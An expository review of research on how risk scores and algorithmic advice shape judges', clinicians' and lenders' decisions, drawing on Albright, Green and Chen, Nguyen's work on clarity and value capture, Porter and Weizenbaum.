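On 8 June 2011, a new Kentucky law added advice to the risk labels. It recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring them to post money, which Albright calls lenient bail. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. A judge could depart from the advice by giving the officer a reason, even one as brief as "flight risk".

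The legislature was responding to a large rise in incarceration, and it chose a generous cut-off. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had previously granted lenient bail in only 32 per cent. To match judges' existing practice, the system would have had to recommend lenient bail only for scores below 4, instead of below 14. The predictions would have been the same with either cut-off. By choosing 14, the legislature in effect gave liberty more weight, relative to the risk of misconduct, than judges had.

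Albright used the new law to test two explanations of how advice affects judges. The first is that advice merely informs them about risk. If so, this advice should not have changed their decisions, because the risk levels were available before the law and officers calculated them the same way afterwards. The second is that advice reduces the blame judges face for some mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the state recommended release. In that case, lenient bail should have become more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but not for high-risk ones.

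The results fit the second explanation. In a sample of more than 130,000 cases, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, from a base of 31 per cent. Lenient bail for high-risk defendants did not rise similarly.

But the law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional, so some judges may have been hearing it for the first time. To estimate how many, Albright looked at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the advice does not. Before the law, defendants just below this boundary were 7.9 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail than those just above it. Afterwards, the gap was 9.9 points. The ratio of the two figures suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the remaining cases, she estimates that the advice itself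 raised the rate of lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points for defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk. Only 16 per cent of those just above that boundary got lenient bail, so this is a relative increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

She also looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the risk factors. The share of them given lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent, even though a judge would hardly need a label to see that they were low risk.

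This is good evidence that advice can affect a decision without telling the judge anything new about risk, although Albright had less than three months of data from before the law. The evidence that advice works by reducing blame is weaker, because the court records do not show what judges feared. Some judges may have accepted the legislature's view of how much liberty should count. Others may have found it easier to follow the advice than to give a reason for departing from it. Why judges followed the advice matters for question substitution, because a judge who comes to agree with the legislature about liberty has reconsidered part of the decision question, while one who wants to avoid blame has not.

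The model in McLaughlin and Spiess's paper shows how blame could change a decision. Suppose that a judge puts both *c*₁ and *c*₂ at 1, so that the threshold is 1/2, and would release a man with a risk of 30 per cent. Now the software advises detention. The judge still thinks the risk is 30 per cent, but expects an extra penalty of 2, perhaps in the form of bad publicity, if the man misses court after a release that went against the advice. The threshold becomes

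1 / (1 + 1 + 2) = 1/4,

and the judge detains him. The judge's estimate of the risk is the same as before, and so is the judge's view of how bad a missed date would be for everyone else. McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that software could sometimes improve decisions by withholding its advice when it is least certain. That is a result about their model, which they did not test on real judges.

### Advising an action or flagging a risk

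The Kentucky advice came with the authority of a state law. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether advice influences decisions similarly when it comes only from software. In an online experiment, 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The instructions were to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

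One group decided without software. The others saw the output of a language model that was either unbiased or biased towards suggesting police help for African-American and Muslim men. Training an existing model on just 2,000 short sentences created the bias. Half of these groups saw advice, such as that the model "thinks you should call for police help", while the other half saw only a flag for risk of violence, or no flag.

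Participants without software showed no significant bias. Among clinicians who got advice from the biased model, the odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. (Odds 1.5 times as high would raise a 25 per cent chance of calling the police to about 33 per cent.) The figures for non-experts were 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical experience did little to reduce the bias. When the same model only flagged a risk, neither group showed a significant bias.

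Clinicians followed the model's advice more than its flags, whether or not the model was biased. Biased advice to call the police multiplied the odds that they would do so by 2.82, while biased flags had no significant effect. Unbiased advice multiplied the odds by 2.74 and unbiased flags by only 1.57, and unbiased flags had no significant effect on non-experts. Flags therefore protect people from a biased model partly because people respond less to flags from any model.

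In this experiment, a flag gave participants almost the same information as the advice, since they already knew that a risk of violence was the only reason to call the police. The stronger effect of the advice is therefore hard to explain by information alone, which agrees with Albright's finding. But the wording may not explain all of it, because people in the advice groups saw a suggestion with every call, while those in the flag groups saw nothing when the model's output favoured medical help. Following biased advice is also a case of overreliance. The experiment doesn't show whether people who saw a flag thought more about what the police might do to the man when they arrived.

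### Matching the output to the task

Software should not always provide less. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of presenting predictions to 302 people from 41 countries, most of them dermatologists or dermatology trainees. Participants assigned each image of a pigmented skin lesion one of seven diagnoses, three malignant and four benign, first on their own and then with help.

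One format gave a neural network's probability for each of the seven diagnoses, another gave only its probability that the lesion was malignant, and a third showed similar images with known diagnoses. The seven probabilities raised accuracy from 63.6 to 77.0 per cent, but the other two formats did not improve it. People spent an average of 16.5 seconds on the similar images, compared with 4.6 seconds on the seven probabilities, and looked at the images less and less as the test went on.

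The single probability failed because it left out distinctions that a doctor needs to name the disease. If a lesion has an 84 per cent chance of being malignant, the most likely diagnosis could be melanoma, which can spread quickly, or basal cell carcinoma, which seldom spreads. How much an output can leave out depends on what the user has to decide. Tschandl and colleagues suggest that the single figure may still be useful for a simpler decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

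The richer format, a list of probabilities, did not protect people from errors. When the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain in accuracy of 9.5 per cent became a median loss of 6.3 per cent, and experts were misled as well as beginners. In general, people rejected the network's first choice only when their own diagnosis was its second or third.

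In a smaller test, eleven dermatologists reconsidered how to treat patients they had previously seen in person, without being told that they had met them. After seeing the seven probabilities, they switched from removing a benign lesion to monitoring it in 7 of 45 decisions. The better prediction improved these decisions, probably because a doctor who learns that a lesion is almost certainly harmless has little reason to remove it. Knowing for certain that a defendant would miss a court date would not settle a bail decision in the same way.

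### The case for simple rules

The American psychologist Paul Meehl argued for relying more on simple rules in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared the forecasts of trained clinicians with those of statistical formulas. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that even crude formulas, which add up a few relevant facts with equal weights, predict surprisingly well. Later reviews have found simple statistical rules at least as accurate as expert judgement in many prediction tasks. One reason is that a formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while a tired or hurried expert may not.

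Kentucky's twelve questions belong to this tradition. They leave out most of what a judge might find interesting about a defendant, but the research suggests that this may not make predictions of misconduct much worse. A judge who ignored the score because the defendant sounded sincere on the phone would probably predict less accurately, unless sounding sincere turned out to be a better predictor than the record.

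But these comparisons need an outcome that shows who was right, such as whether a patient relapsed or a prisoner reoffended. Court files don't record whether a judge was right, all things considered, to release someone. The research therefore supports using a simple rule to estimate *p* but provides no values for *D* and *M*.

Albright makes a related point about ranking. In some American counties, officials rank homeless people by need and allocate the available housing in that order, so the number of homes determines the cut-off. Bail has no such fixed supply, and judges choose how many people must post money as well as which ones. Even a perfectly accurate ranking of defendants by risk does not determine whether to jail a tenth of them or half.

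Another defence of simplification rests more on values than on accuracy. Without a common threshold, each judge applies their own, and the warehouse worker's freedom depends on which judge is on duty. A threshold set by law treats people with the same risk alike, and voters can object to it. Kentucky's legislature was entitled to decide that judges were demanding money too often, but its cut-off could not account for how much detention would harm a particular person.

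So the reason for an override matters. A judge who overrides a recommendation on a hunch about the defendant's risk is replacing the formula's estimate with a personal one, at a task formulas usually do well. But if the judge accepts the estimate and releases the warehouse worker because his children would have nobody to look after them, the judge is using information about *D*, which those comparisons did not test.

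## How seeing a score changes what people weigh

Supporters of risk scores expect a score to improve a judge's estimate of risk without changing how the judge weighs that risk against the harm of jail. Research on how people answer hard questions gives some reason to doubt this, and a few experiments have tested it using simulated bail, loan and sentencing decisions.

### Answering an easier question

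Kahneman (2003), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, explains when people answer an easier question than the one they face, which is called attribute substitution. He and Shane Frederick had proposed the year before that this happens under three conditions. First, what the person wants to judge must not come to mind readily, as their own birthday would. Second, something related must come to mind easily, either because people assess it automatically, as they do with whether they like a thing, or because something has just reminded them of it. Third, slower, more deliberate thinking must fail to catch the substitution. Morewedge and Kahneman (2010), in *Associative Processes in Intuitive Judgment*, likewise trace errors of judgement to two failures: an automatic process produces a faulty intuition, and a controlled process does not detect and correct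 it.

Kahneman cites a survey that asked college students how happy they were with life in general and how many dates they had had in the past month. When the happiness question came first, the correlation between the answers was 0.12, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the dating question came first, it was 0.66. Kahneman infers that counting their dates made students think about how they felt about their love lives, and that they then reported that feeling as their happiness with life in general. The survey did not measure this substitution directly, and some students may have taken the order of the questions as a hint about what sort of happiness they were being asked about.

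An older experiment is harder to explain in that way. It used a description of an imaginary graduate student, Tom W., who is tidy, unsympathetic to other people and fond of corny puns. One group of people ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. A second group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely he was to be studying them. A third group estimated how many students each field had. The psychology students knew that the description came from personality tests of dubious validity, so they should have relied mostly on the size of each field. Instead, their rankings had a correlation of 0.98 with the rankings by resemblance and −0.63 with the estimated sizes. They had apparently judged how closely Tom resembled the students in each field instead of how likely he was to be one of them.

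A risk score on a judge's screen seems to meet the first two conditions. Whether the warehouse worker should go home is a hard question with no natural scale. The worker's chance of missing court is a related question, and the judge does not have to think of it because the software has already supplied a figure.

The third condition depends more on the judge and the courtroom. According to Kahneman, time pressure and a second task make people worse at correcting their intuitions, while training in statistics makes them better at it. Bail hearings often last only a few minutes. Seeing cases side by side also helps. In one experiment, inexperienced traders bid an average of $4.05 for a set of sports cards, and others bid $1.82 for a larger set that contained the same cards plus some in poor condition. When traders saw both sets together, they bid more for the larger one. Judges usually see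 defendants one at a time. If a judge saw the warehouse worker next to a man with the same score and no children, the judge would notice the difference more easily.

All of this is an inference from the theory to the courtroom. The experiments Kahneman describes did not involve risk scores. The experiments on risk scores tested whether people give risk more weight while still remembering the other considerations. They did not test for the stronger effect, a complete swap in which the judge forgets everything but the score.

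### Separating the estimate from the weight

In a small early experiment described by Green and Chen, 83 law students made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment led them to give a high-risk defendant a longer sentence and a low-risk defendant a shorter one. The assessment may have made the students care more about risk, or it may have changed only their estimates of how dangerous each defendant was. The second effect is what supporters of risk assessments intend.

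A researcher cannot tell from the sentences alone which explanation is right. Suppose that two judges each jail the warehouse worker after seeing the 20 per cent score, and that neither would have jailed him without it. The first had guessed the worker's risk at 5 per cent, so the score raised that judge's estimate. The second had already guessed 20 per cent but found the figure more alarming in print. Only the second judge has changed how much risk counts, and a researcher cannot identify that judge without knowing what each of them believed about the risk.

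Green and Chen had some people estimate risk and others make decisions. Asking everyone for both would have been simpler, but a request for an estimate directs attention to risk, much as the question about dates directed students' attention to their love lives. People who had not seen a score would then have been thinking about risk too, and the effect under study might have disappeared. Green and Chen averaged the estimates for each defendant, separately for people who saw the score and people who did not. They took these averages as the *perceived risk* on which the other people had based their decisions.

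The experiment ran online in May 2020, and the analysis covered 2,140 people in the United States, none recruited for experience of courts or lending. Of these, 1,040 considered whether to jail or release defendants before trial, and the other 1,100 considered whether to approve home improvement loans from a government programme for people who cannot get affordable loans from banks. Within each setting, half saw a score, and about three-quarters made decisions while the rest estimated risk. Those who made decisions each considered 30 cases. Those who estimated risk each considered 40 and could earn up to a dollar extra for accuracy.

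Each case was a short profile with seven facts. For defendants, these were age, race, gender, type of offence, number of earlier arrests, number of earlier convictions, and whether the person had ever missed court. For loan applicants, they included income, credit score and the size of the loan. A tutorial explained that risk was only one of several considerations in the decision, and described the others. The researchers produced the risk scores with models trained on real records, and the scores were about as accurate as those in actual use. Participants saw them as percentages in steps of ten, with no label or recommendation, and could use them however they liked.

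The scores made the estimates more accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants. The average perceived risk fell only slightly for defendants, from 40.6 to 38.9 per cent. For loan applicants it fell from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent, because people without the score had greatly overestimated how many borrowers default. Yet participants who saw the scores refused 23.1 per cent of loans, compared with 22.1 per cent among those who saw no score, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the scores had affected only the risk estimates, participants who saw them should have refused far fewer loans.

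### What the regression shows

To find out how the weighing had changed, Green and Chen fitted an equation to the decisions. Leaving out terms for differences between individual participants, between cases and in the order of the cases, it is

ln(odds of jail or refusal) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*S* + *b*₃*RS*.

Here *R* is the perceived risk in units of ten percentage points, so a risk of 30 per cent is 3. *S* is 1 if the decision-maker saw a score and 0 if not. The odds are the chance of jail or refusal divided by the chance of the opposite decision. Taking their logarithm keeps the predicted chance between 0 and 100 per cent.

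If a score changes only what people believe about risk, *b*₂ and *b*₃ should both be zero. Someone who thinks a defendant's risk is 30 per cent would then be equally likely to jail him whether the belief came from a score or from the profile. If *b*₂ is positive and *b*₃ is zero, people who see a score are harsher at every level of risk. If *b*₃ is positive, their decisions depend more strongly on risk.

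For bail, the estimates were *b*₀ = −2.74, *b*₁ = 0.60, *b*₂ = −1.14 and *b*₃ = 0.27. Without a score, a defendant with a perceived risk of 30 per cent has log-odds of −2.74 + 3 × 0.60 = −0.94, which is a 28 per cent chance of jail. A score changes the log-odds by −1.14 + 3 × 0.27 = −0.33, which lowers the chance to 22 per cent. At a perceived risk of 60 per cent, a score changes the log-odds by +0.48, which raises the chance from 70 to 79 per cent.

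For loans, *b*₂ was 0.74, which roughly doubles the odds of refusal at any level of risk, and *b*₃ was too close to zero to matter. The table gives the probabilities calculated from the two fitted equations.

| Perceived risk | Jailed, no score | Jailed, score shown | Loan refused, no score | Loan refused, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.6% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
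| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

Seeing a score made people more sensitive to differences in risk when deciding about bail, and more averse to risk of any size when deciding about loans. The warehouse worker, at 20 per cent, would have been better off with participants who saw his score. The change hurt defendants only when their perceived risk was above about 42 per cent.

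The results can also be put in terms of thresholds. In the bail equation, the level of risk at which jail becomes more likely than release barely moves, from about 46 per cent without a score to about 45 per cent with one. Participants who saw scores did not, on the whole, treat a missed court date as worse in comparison with jail. Their decisions followed risk more closely, which left less room for anything else to make a difference. In the loan equation, the corresponding level falls from about 69 to about 52 per cent, as if a default had become worse in comparison with turning down a family that needs a new roof. (Very few applicants had a perceived risk that high, so these two figures are extrapolations.)

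Green and Chen suggest a possible reason the two settings differed, though their experiment did not test it. People may already think of bail as a matter of risk, so seeing a score strengthens that habit, whereas in a loan programme for poorer households, seeing a score may make them worry about risk more than they did before.

### Racial disparity and refused loans

To estimate how the change in weighing affected outcomes, the researchers applied the fitted patterns to more than 4,000 other defendants and a similar number of loan applicants. They compared a simulation in which scores changed only people's estimates of risk, as supporters expect, with one in which scores also changed the weighing, as they had in the experiment.

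In the bail simulation, the gap between the detention rates of Black and white defendants was 5.6 percentage points if scores changed only the estimates and 7.5 points if they changed the weighing too. The change in weighing therefore increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percentage points, which the paper reports as 1.9 per cent.

When decisions depend more strongly on perceived risk, this gap can widen even if everyone treats Black and white defendants with the same perceived risk identically. In the experiment, participants who saw scores put the average risk at 40.7 per cent for Black defendants and 35.7 per cent for white ones. As the table shows, the reduction in jail is much larger at a perceived risk of 30 per cent than at 40, so white defendants, whose average is lower, benefit more.

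The same change in what people weighed reduced detention for both groups, by 4.9 per cent for white defendants and 3.0 per cent for Black defendants. Better estimates alone would not have reduced it for either group. Someone who cares mainly about how many people are in jail might well welcome this result, but someone more concerned with equal treatment might not.

The loan simulation showed no such compensation. The scores corrected an excessive fear of default, which alone would have lowered the refusal rate from 22.2 to 14.9 per cent. But they also changed how people weighed their decisions, and the rate rose to 23.2 per cent, so applicants gained nothing from the correction. The paper reports the difference between 14.9 and 23.2 as an 8.3 per cent reduction in government aid. As a share of the loans the programme would otherwise have made, the reduction is nearly one in ten.

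Participants did not seem to notice any of this. Afterwards, the researchers asked those who had made decisions to divide 100 points among four considerations according to how much a judge or loan officer should value each. In the bail setting, people who had seen scores gave the defendant's freedom 26.7 points, compared with 25.8 from people who had not. None of the differences was statistically significant in either setting. People who had seen scores even expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. This fits the third condition for attribute substitution, that people do not catch the substitution on reflection, but it does not prove it. The points measure what people think an official should value, and someone might know that their own decisions had fallen short of that.

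### Doubts about perceived risk

The weakest part of the design is the measure of perceived risk, because the participants who made decisions never said how risky a defendant seemed. Perceived risk was the average of about eighteen other people's estimates, which varied widely, with a typical spread of about 22 percentage points. Separate groups were necessary, but the results therefore depend on the assumption that people who decide see about the same risk as people who estimate.

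Green and Chen consider several other explanations of their results, including that a score might make people more confident in their estimates, so that they act on them more firmly. That could explain the steeper response in the bail setting. But in the loan setting, people who were more confident that an applicant was safe should have been more willing to approve the loan, and refusals rose even for applicants whose perceived risk was near zero. Participants who saw scores also did not report more confidence.

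For bail, it is harder to exclude the related possibility that seeing a score brought people's estimates of risk closer together, making the average a better description of what each person believed. Decisions would then appear to follow perceived risk more closely even if nobody had changed how much weight they gave it. The paper does not report whether estimates varied less among people who saw scores. This explanation also does not explain the loan results, where the response to risk became no steeper.

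The loan results have a different weakness. People without the score put the average risk of default at 38.5 per cent, but about 15 per cent of the borrowers in the sample defaulted. Someone who has to enter a percentage may choose one that is much too high, while someone who only has to approve or refuse a loan may have a vague and more realistic sense that most borrowers repay. If so, seeing the score would have corrected the percentages but added little to what people deciding on loans already knew, and the unchanged refusal rate would have wrongly appeared in the regression as greater aversion to risk.

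Green and Chen reject the idea that the two groups saw risk differently. They point out that although the score reduced the perceived risk of 92.3 per cent of applicants, only 52.0 per cent of those applicants became less likely to be refused. They argue that a difference in perceived risk could explain this only if the score lowered one group's estimates and raised the other's. That does seem odd if both groups started with the same estimates, but less so if the people making decisions started with much lower ones, because a score of 20 per cent would lower the estimate of someone who had guessed 40 and raise that of someone who had guessed 10.

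### When poverty stops being an excuse

Experience might protect judges from such effects. *Impact of risk assessment on judges' fairness in sentencing relatively poor defendants* (2020) describes an experiment with 340 judges with sentencing experience. Each read one of four versions of a case and chose probation, jail or prison. The versions differed only in whether the defendant was relatively poor or affluent and whether the judge received risk assessment information.

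The same information made judges less likely to send the affluent defendant to jail or prison and more likely to send the poor one there. This remained true after the researchers controlled for each judge's sex, race, political orientation and jurisdiction.

The paper's explanation is that the assessment led judges to ask a different question about the same fact. A sentence depends partly on how much blame a person deserves for a past crime and partly on how likely they are to commit another. Poverty makes a person seem less to blame but more likely to reoffend. If a man stole copper pipe when he was two months behind on his rent, a judge thinking about blame may see the debt as a reason for mercy, since he would have had less excuse with money in the bank, while one thinking about reoffending may see it as a reason for prison, since he will still owe the rent when he gets out.

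This is close to question substitution. Once the judge is mainly asking about risk, the defendant's poverty counts against him, when it used to count in his favour. This can happen without the judge overlooking his poverty or believing anything false about it.

Green and Chen object that this experiment, like the one with law students, measured only decisions, so it cannot show whether the judges gave risk more weight or merely changed their estimates of it. The objection is weaker here than against the law student experiment. Judges received the same risk information about both men, which on its own should have made their estimates for the two more alike. Better estimates alone could explain the result only if judges without the information thought the affluent man riskier than the information suggested and the poor man less risky. That is possible, but if judges tend to associate poverty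 with reoffending, as the paper's explanation supposes, it would be surprising.

A stronger reason for caution is that the explanation in terms of blame and risk came after an unexpected result. The researchers had tentatively expected the defendant's class to affect sentences in the same way with or without the assessment. The experiment also didn't directly show that the judges had shifted from thinking about blame to thinking about risk. A follow-up could use Green and Chen's design and have separate groups of judges rate how much each man is to blame and how likely he is to reoffend. The result also comes from versions of a single case, and it might differ for a crime in which poverty offers no excuse, such as drunk driving.

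### Whether more weight on risk is a mistake

Green and Chen's participants were online workers, not judges, and the experiment with judges partly answers that objection. Green and Chen add that judges and financial professionals show many of the same biases as other people in experiments, and that some biases are stronger in financial professionals. They also acknowledge that specialised knowledge and professional identity affect how practitioners respond to scores. Both experiments used written cases, in which decisions sent nobody to jail and mistakes drew no press coverage, so neither shows how judges decide real cases in court.

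The written cases in Green and Chen's experiment also left out much of what makes bail difficult. They gave seven facts about each defendant, none of which concerned a job, children or a sick parent. Participants could value liberty in general, but they could not tell whether six weeks in jail would harm one man more than another. The experiment therefore could not test whether a score makes people overlook the warehouse worker's children. A fuller file might weaken the effect of a score by giving people more to think about, or it might equally strengthen it, because people with a long file to read welcome a single number.

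Even if the effect is real, giving risk more weight could be an improvement, because people deciding without a score do not necessarily weigh things well. Their decisions may reflect respect for liberty, but also a dislike of young men or of drug offences. A score that reduced all of these influences could do more good than harm. In the bail simulation, the change in weighing led participants to jail fewer of the defendants who would have caused no trouble. The proportion of decisions that matched defendants' later behaviour rose from 57.7 to 60.4 per cent. Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks when they report such figures, because this measure treats a bail decision as if it were only a prediction. But a judge who jails fewer people, and more often picks the ones who would have missed court or been rearrested, has achieved something on almost any view of bail.

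The loan results are harder to defend in this way. The change in weighing lowered the corresponding figure from 75.6 to 70.7 per cent, which cancelled out the entire benefit of better estimates. The programme in the experiment existed to lend to people whom banks consider too risky, so greater aversion to risk worked against its purpose, even if one could argue that people without scores had been too free with public money.

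The two experiments can show that the weighing changed, but not that it got worse, because neither includes a standard for how much risk should count. Green and Chen object mainly to how such a change would come about. Kentucky's legislature gave liberty more weight openly, by passing a law. A court that buys software to improve its predictions has not decided that liberty should count for less, but its judges may start giving it less weight while sincerely reporting that they weigh it as before.

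## Why a clear answer ends inquiry

The judge could always find out more about the warehouse worker, for example by calling his employer to ask whether the job could be kept open, or his sister to ask whether she could take the children. But thirty-nine other defendants are waiting, so at some point the judge has to decide that this case has had enough thought. In *The seductions of clarity* (2021), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen offers a theory of how people decide they have thought enough, and why a number might lead them to stop too soon.

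### From a feeling to a stopping point

Nguyen argues that people with limited time need a rough way to tell when they have thought enough about a practical question, because a new consideration can always turn up. In his view, they often rely on the feeling of clarity, so they keep thinking when a matter confuses them and move on when it seems clear. But he notes that they can have this feeling without understanding the matter. Making sure they fully understand it would require the exhaustive investigation that a quick signal is meant to avoid. He concludes that anything that produces the feeling without the understanding can make people stop before they discover what they have missed.

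In his account, clarity moves a question below more pressing ones. He does not claim that it closes the question for good, or that it is the only such signal.

Some of the support comes from psychology. People are readier to believe a statement if they have met it before or if it is printed in a more legible font. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach, whose analysis Nguyen cites, concluded that trusting what is easy to process works well for someone who meets more true statements than false ones. Nguyen concedes that hardly anybody would abandon an important inquiry over a font, but he thinks a fuller imitation of understanding would have more effect. People who understand a subject can sort new cases quickly, see how they are connected, and explain them to others. A set of ideas that makes all of this easy will feel like understanding, however inaccurate it is. A conspiracy theory does this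 because it supplies a ready explanation for any event, and even for the evidence against it.

His other example is the numbers and categories that institutions use. At a university where he once worked, he entered his students' scores on a multiple-choice test of critical thinking into a database. The database linked them to "learning outcomes" for the course, the department and the college, and finally to the university's core values, and each new entry updated the figures at every level. He could see how everything was connected, and could defend his course in terms that any administrator would accept. He would have felt just as much in command if the test had measured nothing worth teaching. Nobody had to intend this effect, just as nobody has to intend an excellent pastry shop to be, as he observes, a bad place for someone trying to eat healthily.

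A risk score offers less than this, since "20 per cent" explains nothing about the warehouse worker. It does make it easier to act and give reasons, because the judge can compare him with the previous defendant and defend the order in a sentence any colleague will follow. So if the theory applies to bail, the judge probably feels clear about what to do rather than about the man. Nguyen also argues that institutions quickly accept claims made in their standard terms and question other claims at length. Defence counsel who mentions the children may have to explain where their mother is and why no neighbour can help, while no one questions the score.

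False clarity does the least harm where mistakes are obvious. Engineers will revise their theory if their bridges keep falling down, but a mistaken judgement about values causes no visible failure that would prompt a correction. For example, court records will not show that a judge jailed someone needlessly.

The theory could explain why people fail to catch an attribute substitution, since the easier answer would make them feel that there is nothing left to check. Wang raises a similar worry about writing with language models. But Nguyen presents the second premise as a supposition. He argues that it would explain scattered findings in psychology, history and sociology all at once, which he says makes it a plausible hypothesis that needs more empirical work.

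### What a number loses on the way

Institutions also prefer numbers for reasons that do not depend on how clarity feels. The historian Theodore Porter described these reasons in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, restates the argument and calls quantification a "technology of distance". People who work closely together can rely on unwritten knowledge, but strangers need something explicit that means the same to everyone.

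A measure that distant officials can use has to leave out whatever only a local person could interpret. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) retells one of Porter's examples. The English once measured land in hides, and a hide was as much land as an average family needed to live on. It was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only people who knew the soil, the weather and the game could say how big it was. An acre is the same size everywhere, so an official in a distant capital can record acres, add them up and check them. A king who gives each of his soldiers ten acres can prove that he has treated them equally, although a soldier given poor land may starve. Similarly, any clerk in any county can count missed court dates, because the count leaves out why the person was absent, such as a bus that didn't come.

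Porter puts more weight on distrust than on distance. His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and canals. Its engineers had their own ideas about which rivers were suitable, and settled much of the rest with politicians. A 1936 law then required the benefits of any flood-control project to exceed its costs. Electricity companies and railways, which did not want the competition, attacked the Corps's figures at hearings. Worse, a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, wanted to build the same dam on the Kings River in California, and its methods gave a contradictory answer. That dispute lasted more than ten years. Uniform rules for calculating costs and benefits seemed the only way to avoid another, and the engineers gave up some of their discretion because outsiders would no longer accept their judgement.

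On this account, professions that insist on strict calculation are often weak. American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures mislead without expert interpretation, and they largely lost to regulators who wanted standard categories. Scientists with more prestige can be informal. Issues in Science and Technology's *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book, highlights his finding that high-energy physicists depend heavily on knowing which colleagues to believe.

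Porter's officials are more aware than Nguyen's users of the complications they leave out. In an essay written twenty-five years after his book *Trust in Numbers*, and under the same title, Porter says he meant a "more or less conscious decision to put aside complications", not blind faith in calculation. An engineer who does this knows what the complications were. Nguyen describes someone who has lost sight of them or never knew them.

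Both descriptions can be true of the same number as it passes from one person to another. The Kentucky officer knew about the friends who had not picked up, but the judge heard only "high". Warnings about a number may also be lost. The United Nations ranks countries by quality of life in its Human Development Index. Nguyen, drawing on the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, reports that the committee behind the index published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked to improve their rank, though a higher rank brought no concrete reward.

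### Value capture

Nguyen calls this *value capture*, and sets three conditions for it. First, a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Second, their surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit version of some value, usually a simplified or numerical one. Third, this version, unmodified, comes to dominate their reasoning in that area. He gives the example of two friends of a relative who wore fitness trackers on a long European holiday. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and he doubts that they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art.

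Value capture differs from responding to incentives. Before US News and World Report began ranking American law schools, many pursued distinct missions, such as serving poor communities nearby. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder found that schools that kept to such missions fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants. Nguyen thinks incentives alone can explain the administrators' behaviour, since they might pursue a higher rank without caring about it. But Nguyen counts many prospective students as captured, because they stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education and took the best school to be the highest-ranked one they could get into.

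Value capture also lasts longer than question substitution. A judge who answers the wrong question in one hearing can still answer the right one in the next. A judge whose values have been captured would come to think a month had gone well if everyone he released returned to court.

The judge might still speak warmly of liberty. In what Nguyen calls *application capture*, people describe their values as they always did but let a metric determine how they apply them. For example, a scholar might profess a love of wisdom but judge each of her articles by its citations. Green and Chen's results look rather like this, since seeing scores changed participants' decisions but not how much they said officials should value freedom. But each participant took part in a single online experiment, which left very little time for their values to change, so the results show at most how application capture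 might begin.

Nguyen objects to value capture because he thinks people live better by values they have adjusted to their own circumstances, not because the values come from outside, as most people's do at first. Rock climbing made him miserable while he tried to move up the sport's difficulty scale, but he enjoyed it once he looked for elegant climbs instead. Nobody can adjust an institutional metric this way, because it has to mean the same thing for everyone.

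This argument is less persuasive for judges than for climbers, because a defendant has no reason to want a judge whose idea of justice suits the judge's own temperament. It works better for whole courts, and Nguyen does extend it to groups. A rural county with no buses may have good reason to treat a missed court date more leniently than a city does. But even a group that picks its own measure will lose something. The humanities departments at Nguyen's university once agreed on two targets to defend themselves against budget cuts: 5 per cent more posts and a more diverse staff. He would have liked to add creative work, but nobody knew how to track it over the years.

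His popular book *The Score*, published in January 2026, widens the theory. He told Prospect (*C Thi Nguyen*, 2026) that he set out to explain the effect of algorithms and game-like apps over the past twenty years, and came to see them as the latest stage of a 400-year growth of bureaucratic record-keeping. He calls the difference between what is important and what bureaucracies can easily track "the gap". The University of Utah's announcement of the book, *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen's New Book 'The Score' Shines Light* (2026), applies this idea to machine learning. Software trained on institutional records is likely to inherit their omissions, so a program that predicts students' success from graduation rates will miss any growth in their curiosity. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had the same kind of fault. Value capture would add another fault if the staff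 came to think their task was to find expensive patients.

### Weizenbaum and the limits of calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had earlier reached some of the same conclusions from a different starting point. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions, and it disturbed him that some psychiatrists saw it as a step towards automatic therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some things, even if they can. He distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which takes judgement, and he thought judgement came from living a human life. He thought it obscene even to ask, as his colleague John McCarthy had, what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer.

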